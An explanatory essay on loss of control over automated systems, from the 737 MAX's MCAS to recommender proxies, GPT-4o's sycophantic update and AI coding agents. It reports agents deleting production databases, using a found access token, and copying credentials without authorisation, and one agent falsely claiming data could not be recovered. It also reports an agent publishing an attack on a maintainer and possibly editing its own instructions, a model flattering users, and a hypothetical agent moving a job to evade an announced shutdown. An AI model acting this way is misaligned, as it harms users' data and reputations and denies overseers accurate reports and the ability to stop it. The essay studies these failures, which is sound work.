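The crew of flight 610 could therefore have stopped MCAS for good, but they lacked the knowledge to do so. Their manuals and training contained nothing about MCAS. An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on their aircraft because Boeing's display software had mistakenly tied it to an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings. The crew did use the switch on the wheel, but it stopped MCAS for only five seconds at a time.

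### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned pilots in an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, which required crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, still crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the crew reported a flight control problem just after take-off and that all 157 people on board died. One sensor had again sent false readings, and MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly, until the aircraft struck the ground.

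Investigators disagreed about how to explain this. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report named only MCAS activation as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because, it said, the Ethiopian report had left them out (NTSB, 2022). The NTSB believed a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months earlier.

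The NTSB's second point makes ignorance a weaker explanation here than in the Lion Air crash, though it doesn't rule it out. The airline had been sent a document, but the pilots still had to make a correct diagnosis amid many warnings while the nose kept dropping. The FAA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It found that neither MAX crew had been able to manage the stabiliser and the other effects of the failed sensor, and it then required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Time is therefore the best candidate for the link in the control loop that failed on flight 302.

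### Changing who prevails

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, which makes a false activation less likely. MCAS may now activate only once each time the sensors show a high angle, rather than repeatedly while the angle stays high. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can still control the aircraft with the elevator even if that one activation is a mistake. The FAA also describes a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops erroneous stabiliser commands, a working sensor alert on every aircraft, and new procedures and training.

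Of these changes, the limit on the software's authority does the most to keep pilots in control, because it works even when the others fail, for example when both sensors are wrong or the pilots misread an alert. If the software cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter, the crew have time to work out the problem.

For the A300, regulators chose to have the autopilot disconnect when the pilot opposed it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reports that France ordered the existing modification in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to install it. China Airlines finished in early September. The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, which the modification did not do. Below 400 feet, if a pilot held the wheel against a modified autopilot in go-around mode, the aircraft could still end up out of trim.

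Automation that resists its operator is not always defective. Stall protections exist because pilots sometimes stall aircraft, and if pilots can cancel a protection, some will do so when they need it. If the sensor on flight 610 had been right, a renewed nose-down command could have been useful. On the MAX, the danger came from combining persistent commands with too much authority and a single source of information.

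### Three kinds of resistance

Neither the A300's autopilot nor MCAS represented the pilots as people who might switch it off. Both systems counteracted the pilots' corrections because engineers had written rules that moved the stabiliser back under certain conditions. Nobody intended the rules to do this to a pilot, but anyone who had the specification and thought of the right case could have predicted that they would.

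Resistance can also arise as a side effect of pursuing a task. Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to convert 10,000 files and then stops the conversion halfway. The agent finds that the work has halted and restarts it to finish the task, as it would after a crash. No engineer wrote a rule for undoing the operator's decision, and the agent may have no information that the stop was deliberate.

Finally, a system can *choose to resist because it predicts that it will be stopped*. The same agent might read a message saying that the operator will end the job at noon, and move the job to another computer at 11:55. This requires some model of the coming interruption, which MCAS never had. It is harder to tell whether language models that avoid shutdown in experiments do so for this reason.

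A log of one incident may not be enough to tell these cases apart, since in each the activity can stop and then resume. An experimenter can learn more by repeating the situation and changing one thing at a time.

| Kind of resistance | If stopping no longer prevents the task from being completed | If the system learns in advance that a stop is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Built in by design | Continues whenever the rule's conditions hold | No change |
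| Side effect of a task | Disappears | No precautions before the stop |
| Chosen with foresight | May continue, depending on the system's goal | Precautions appear before the stop |

The most telling evidence is a precaution that the system takes only when it has information about a coming stop, but even this needs careful interpretation. An agent may foresee a stop and evade it purely to finish its task, in which case both its foresight and its task cause the resistance. A language model may also have learned to respond to the word "shutdown" in a certain way, which would look like foresight without involving any. Varying the wording and the method of stopping would help expose such a habit. A system that foresees being stopped might also behave differently if it detects the experiment.

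There is little doubt that cutting power to the stabiliser's motor stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, since the software had no other way to move it. On the night before the Lion Air crash, the flight recorder logged one more automatic nose-down command after the earlier crew had cut the power, and the stabiliser did not move.

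## Systems that pursue a measurable stand-in: recommenders and chatbots

MCAS pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down because a faulty sensor gave it a false reading. A system with accurate readings can also do harm if it measures something other than what people wanted from it. Recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos each user sees, usually optimize for a proxy for what users want, such as clicks, comments or minutes of viewing.

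Proxy pursuit is harmful when a system increases its proxy measure in a way that damages the goal the proxy stands for, or something else people care about. A recommender that gets more clicks by finding better articles is also pursuing a proxy, but harmlessly.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, uses the remark to explain how optimisation can magnify a small error in a goal. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the law and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

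*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will sign some tall people who play badly. In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where it no longer correlates with the goal. In the causal form, raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because something else caused both. Good answers from a chatbot may tend to be long because they are informative, but selecting for length, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, can produce longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, somebody who knows the proxy games it.

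An operator needs to know how the real aim responds as optimisation gets stronger, because the remedy depends on it. Suppose a news site ranks articles by the number of comments. If readers mostly comment to complain, even a slight preference for much-discussed articles makes the site worse, and the measure needs replacing. If readers mostly comment on articles that interest them, a slight preference helps, and the trouble begins only when the site shows nothing but the most discussed articles, because the few at the very top got there by provoking arguments. In that case, the operator may only need to weaken the preference or add a second measure.

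Testing at ordinary optimisation strength will expose a poor measure but can miss one that fails only under stronger optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. The paper proves that which of these occurs depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

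### A small difference, repeated

A recommender can also turn a slight preference into a large one through a feedback loop. Suppose a platform carries angry posts and calm posts, and at first shows equal numbers of each. Users click on 11% of the angry posts they see and 10% of the calm ones. In every later round, each kind gets exposure in proportion to its clicks in the round before. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by a factor of 1.1 each time:

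*angry share after n rounds = 1.1ⁿ ÷ (1.1ⁿ + 1)*

Angry posts have about 72% of the exposure after 10 rounds and 91% after 24. Users' tastes haven't changed, and they still click on one calm post in ten. But an analyst who looked only at the click totals at that point would see almost eleven clicks on angry posts for every click on a calm one, and might reasonably conclude that users wanted little else.

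The difference compounds because the platform counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each kind of post. Dividing clicks by views removes the compounding. Another remedy is to split some of the exposure, here a fifth, equally among the kinds of post regardless of clicks.

| How the platform shares out exposure | Angry share after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
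| By total clicks | 52% | 62% | 72% | 91% |
| By total clicks, with a fifth split equally | 52% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| By clicks per view | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

A feed that always puts the highest-scoring post first would favour the 11% kind immediately, even if it divided clicks by views. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted the chance that a particular user would engage with a particular tweet in any of ten ways (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). This prediction is closer to clicks per view than to total clicks, so it avoids the crudest version of the loop.

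Platforms also adjust what they count. Facebook tested giving angry reactions less influence, and planned to stop clickbait, bullying and excessive comments from adding to its main engagement measure. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin for Gizmodo, catalogues the internal documents that describe both steps. Surveys and "do not recommend" buttons offer a signal that doesn't depend on engagement, but Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely get this feedback, so engagement remains the main target.

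None of these adjustments stops the people who write the posts from learning what the ranking favours.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook began to rebuild its News Feed, the list of posts that users see first, around a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describe the change and what staff found out about it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that interacting with other people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. According to the documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually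 stop using Facebook.

Facebook measured success with a point system. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the users were connected. Before those multipliers, a post that provoked ten long comments scored 300 points, 100 more than a post with 200 likes.

The change worked by its own measure. People spent less time on the platform, as Facebook had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many users felt that their feeds had got worse, according to repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018.

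That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was spreading best. One post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti also had another reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

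Political parties adapted too. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the parties, which have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own negative campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. Those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise by themselves.

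MSI seems to have failed in two ways that operators need to distinguish. Comments were a doubtful measure of meaning from the beginning, because people comment when they argue with strangers as well as when they talk to friends. The measure then got worse as publishers and political parties learned to write posts that scored well on it, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

### What ranking puts in front of people

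In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied how much of the anger in a Twitter feed comes from the ranking and how much from the user's own choice of whom to follow, which can't be determined from staff memos. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

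The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the unranked ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread in ratings), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, users felt slightly worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users liked the ranked tweets a little better overall, by 0.06, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted to see in general, but a bad proxy for which political tweets they wanted to see.

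Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets that users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it left out tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want fixes one fault of the engagement proxy and may narrow the feed, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

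A newer study of the same platform, now called X, suggests that the mismatch comes from how the algorithm selects posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 US users with those expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from among these tended to go against the users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and it disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

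Replies may be responsible. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts they object to. Each angry reply would then bring more posts of the kind that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this feedback loop causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

### What it does to their attitudes

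There is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they think, and several large experiments found no such effect.

The largest study took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility to the other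 party changed significantly.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. This also left political attitudes unchanged, but those users knew less about the news afterward. Facebook's staff had identified reshares as a carrier of misinformation. They were partly right, but more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, according to Guess, whom Princeton SPIA quotes. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, so its involvement is not a strong reason to dismiss them.

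A better reason for caution is that the experiments could detect only part of any effect. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, makes this argument in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, written for the Integrity Institute. The experiments changed individual people's feeds for a short time and left friends, family, politicians and newspapers as they were. They put the effect on hostility between parties below 0.03 standard deviations, while that hostility had grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments found. Even at 20 times, it would be under 0.6 standard deviations, or about half of the rise. He doubts that social media caused most of the growth, since polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and other countries with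 the same platforms don't show a similar increase.

More precise changes to the feed do have a measurable effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, and used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views. The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024 with 1,256 participants, using the first three days as a baseline. One group saw about 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw about 23% more.

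Participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in US partisan hostility. Two degrees out of 100 is a small shift, though the comparison makes a week's change sound dramatic, and the margin of error around each estimate nearly included zero. Anger and sadness also shifted by around four or five points while people were using the feed, but the effect was gone by the post-experiment survey.

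In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back, although that part of the experiment was three times larger and so better able to detect a change. Neither switch affected partisanship or hostility between parties.

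Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference, which is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This may also explain why the 2020 Facebook experiment found no effect, since it only switched ranking off. This matters for control because a platform can quickly reverse a change to its ranking, but its earlier effects on users may remain.

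The evidence does not fully support critics' long-standing accusation that YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extreme videos. Audits before 2022 gave mixed results. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) attributes this partly to records of real viewing, which cannot separate the algorithm's influence from other causes.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the recommender's effect from the user's own choices. They gave several automated accounts the same viewing history, taken from a real person. After 60 videos, one account continued with what that person had watched, and the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real user had, especially when the user was a heavy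 consumer of far-right videos. When an account switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage. This quick adjustment limits how far a feedback loop between viewing and recommendations can run. The viewing histories date from after YouTube overhauled its recommendations in 2019, so the result can't rule out that the earlier version pushed users toward partisan material.

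Deliberately slanted recommendations also seem to have little short-term effect on polarization. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found limited effects in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, which is very little compared with years of daily use.

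### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Language models can fail in the same way because developers train them on measures of what people like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, went wrong during this training.

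The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI also changed how it used memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to users' mental health.

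Thumbs-up data seems to fail as a measure only when a developer relies on it too heavily. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the data is informative. But users also tend to reward agreement, and that tendency can dominate when other signals are given less weight. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, takes a harsher view and calls any use of thumbs-up data risky. It is uncertain how much this data was to blame for the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

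OpenAI's checks before release shared a weakness with its training. It tried the model on a small number of users, and the measures it collects in such trials include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also used in training. The model had been trained to win approval, so it did well. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

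The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days, and most of that time passed before OpenAI recognised the problem. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

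OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' judgement block a launch even when the metrics look good. Testers can catch problems that the metrics miss, but this safeguard works only if the company is willing to delay a model its users appear to love.

### Whether the company had lost control

Facebook's managers could change the ranking at any time, and by 2019 their staff had told them about its effects, so one could fairly object that this was a business decision rather than a loss of control.

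The history of the proposed repairs mostly supports the objection. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting posts that had travelled far from their original author through reshares. Facebook later tested removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would keep sharing and commenting on, and found that less false content spread. It made this change for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked to extend it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook did not announce wider tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts until August 2021.

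One possible reply is that Facebook could control the formula without being able to control its results. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. This explanation fits early 2018, when Facebook wanted friendlier conversations and got angrier ones, but it fits April 2020 poorly, because by then Facebook had tested a fix and was already using it on some posts.

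Zuckerberg's condition reveals a weakness in the control loop, because it meant judging a repair to the proxy by the proxy itself. If arguments raise MSI, then any repair that reduces arguments will tend to lower it. An organisation that works this way can see a fault and still reject every remedy for it. The loss of engagement may have been smaller than Zuckerberg feared, since Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop when they ranked hostile posts lower. But their study took place on another platform and was far too small to detect the slight losses that matter to a company of Facebook's size. In any case, Zuckerberg could have chosen a different test.

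Facebook therefore didn't fully understand its system for some months in 2018, when the ranking had effects that nobody had approved and staff were still working out what they were. After that, it could control the ranking but seldom did. It could apparently have managed without MSI. In 2020, the year it removed the boost from civic and health posts, it took in $86 billion, nearly all from advertising.

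The GPT-4o update was a shorter episode but fits the definition of a lost control loop better. The model's behaviour violated OpenAI's written rules, the company's tests missed the problem, and the company wanted to remove the update as soon as it understood what was wrong. The model did not obstruct its removal. The episode would be a deviation at most in the scheme that Stix and colleagues use.

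## Agents that exceed their instructions in everyday use

The faulty GPT-4o update could harm people only through what it wrote to them. People now also let agents delete files, spend money and publish articles in ordinary work. Overreach is when an agent knowingly exceeds the scope of its task or permissions. So that an outsider can check whether a program did this knowingly, the limit must have been in the text the agent was working from, and what the agent wrote or did before exceeding it must show that it had registered the limit.

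Simpler mistakes can look like overreach afterwards. An agent told to delete an old customer list may misunderstand which list its operator means, or it may know which list is meant but be wrong about which file holds it. Overreach is easier to recognise when the agent first acknowledges the limit. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), Crane mentions a user of the coding tool Cursor who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. The feature that should have enforced such restrictions also failed, and a member of Cursor's team admitted that it had a bug.

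### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where people create programs by telling an agent what they want. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, Replit hosted both the app and its database of business contacts, and Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that nothing should be changed until further notice, but when he came back it had erased the database.

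The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the restore anyway, and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

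Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating live databases from development ones and built a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction in the conversation, which the platform did not enforce. Because the order was explicit, this is a strong candidate for overreach, though the agent may have understood a code freeze to exclude data. Lemkin's posts mostly record what the agent wrote after the deletion, which can't establish how it had interpreted the order.

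The loss of the DataTalks.Club database was closer to an ordinary mistake. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site, which offers data courses, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work was done with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and records everything it manages in a state file. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

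Grigorev had a new computer, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started building everything again. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the new items with the originals. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and he did not notice. It then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created the duplicates and this would be "cleaner and simpler".

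That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent go ahead. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. When he asked where the database was, the agent told him it was gone. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

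The agent broke the instruction to delete only duplicates, but apparently because it misjudged what the command would affect. It had announced the step and given its reason. Human approval did not prevent the error because the person who approved the step had made the same mistake.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system did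 not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups that Railway stored on the same volume.

The newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

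Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full authority, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that PocketOS could have chosen. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest kind the easiest to pick.

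The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. That may explain why the agent picked the wrong volume, but not why it went looking for a token. The agent exceeded its task whatever it believed about the volume, because nobody had asked it to delete anything, even in staging, or given it that token for the job. It is less clear whether the agent also broke a written rule. The rule it later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording.

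### An attack on a maintainer and a runaway bill

Agents can also overstep without deleting anything. In February 2026, an agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). In the post, it accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it, according to 404 Media.

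The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on Shambaugh's site The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's explanation. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not other people. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file described it as a programming god and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online.

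The agent was allowed to edit that file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. If the agent added the line, it rewrote its own instructions with the operator's permission. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He points to 59 hours of continuous activity and to long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. 404 Media is more sceptical of such stories because there had been a lot of human activity on a social network supposedly for AI agents. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

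The accounting agent's case is less well documented. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it from press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, which does not name the company. A financial-services provider had an agent correct anomalies in its ledger and let it read and change billing databases directly. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. Churchill doesn't mention what the agent reported to anyone, or whether the company recovered any money.

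This agent disregarded no instruction, because nobody had told it to stop after a certain number of attempts. It was spending more than $800 a minute, so a spending alert could easily have come too late. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a call appears in the log within minutes, but its cost takes about a day to reach the billing data, according to InfoQ (2026). A cap that the system checks before each call, like the pre-trade limits that Knight Capital lacked, would have stopped the spending in time.

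### Unrequested deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol

Single cases can't show whether overreach is becoming more common, because people publicise the dramatic ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released that July, compares two models more systematically. OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions inside the company and had both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so no real systems could be damaged. An automated monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

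GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI attributes this to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that the new model's greater persistence is partly responsible, and it found the effect stronger when the system prompt stressed persistence. It observed no level 4 actions, which are those that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

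In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware). The model could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. In another case, the model had to keep running a job that could not read its files. It searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation. The agent at PocketOS had done much the same with the token.

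Customers soon reported deletions too. The investor Matt Shumer said that the model had removed almost all the files on his Mac, and acknowledged that he had given it full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, said that in a handful of cases, most of them with full access and no sandbox, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). If so, these deletions were accidents and are weak evidence of whether the model respects limits. The virtual machine incident is better evidence of overreach, because the model had a list of names and went outside it.

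### The four questions

| Case | Was the action unauthorised? | Could people see it? | Could they stop it? | Did the system make stopping it harder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, there was an explicit freeze | Only afterwards | No, but they could undo it | Yes, by wrongly ruling out recovery |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, beyond the duplicates | Yes, the agent announced it | Yes, but the operator saw no reason to | No, though its explanation was reassuring |
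| PocketOS | Yes | Only afterwards | No | No |
| MJ Rathbun | Unclear, given the operator's broad instructions | Yes, it was public | Not before publication, but the agent could be switched off | No |
| Accounting agent | No single call was, but nobody approved the total | Not soon enough | Yes, once they noticed | No sign of it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's virtual machines | Yes | Not before the damage | Yes, when the user objected | No |

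Most of these agents stopped, or would have stopped, as soon as somebody told them to. But the deletions did their damage in a single step, so faster supervisors would not have helped. PocketOS had nine seconds to act, compared with 45 minutes for Knight Capital's staff. A safeguard against this kind of failure has to block the action or make it reversible. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours before carrying them out, but the route the agent used had no delay. Railway has since added the same delay there, which gives operators time to notice an error.

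The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had time to intervene but left it running for six days after the attack. The operator's only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to act more professionally. A damaged reputation also cannot be restored from a backup.

The Replit agent is the only one that clearly hindered a repair, which it did by making a false statement, whether deliberately or by mistake.

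### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane published this as a written confession, and many headlines followed. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026) advised readers to be skeptical of such details, since some of them came from the chatbot.

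That advice is sound because a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by continuing from the text before it. In this case that text included the deletion, the rules and a question from a customer who had just lost his data. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation whether or not those rules affected the decision. The model can reread what it wrote earlier, but it has no reliable record of the computation that led it to choose a command.

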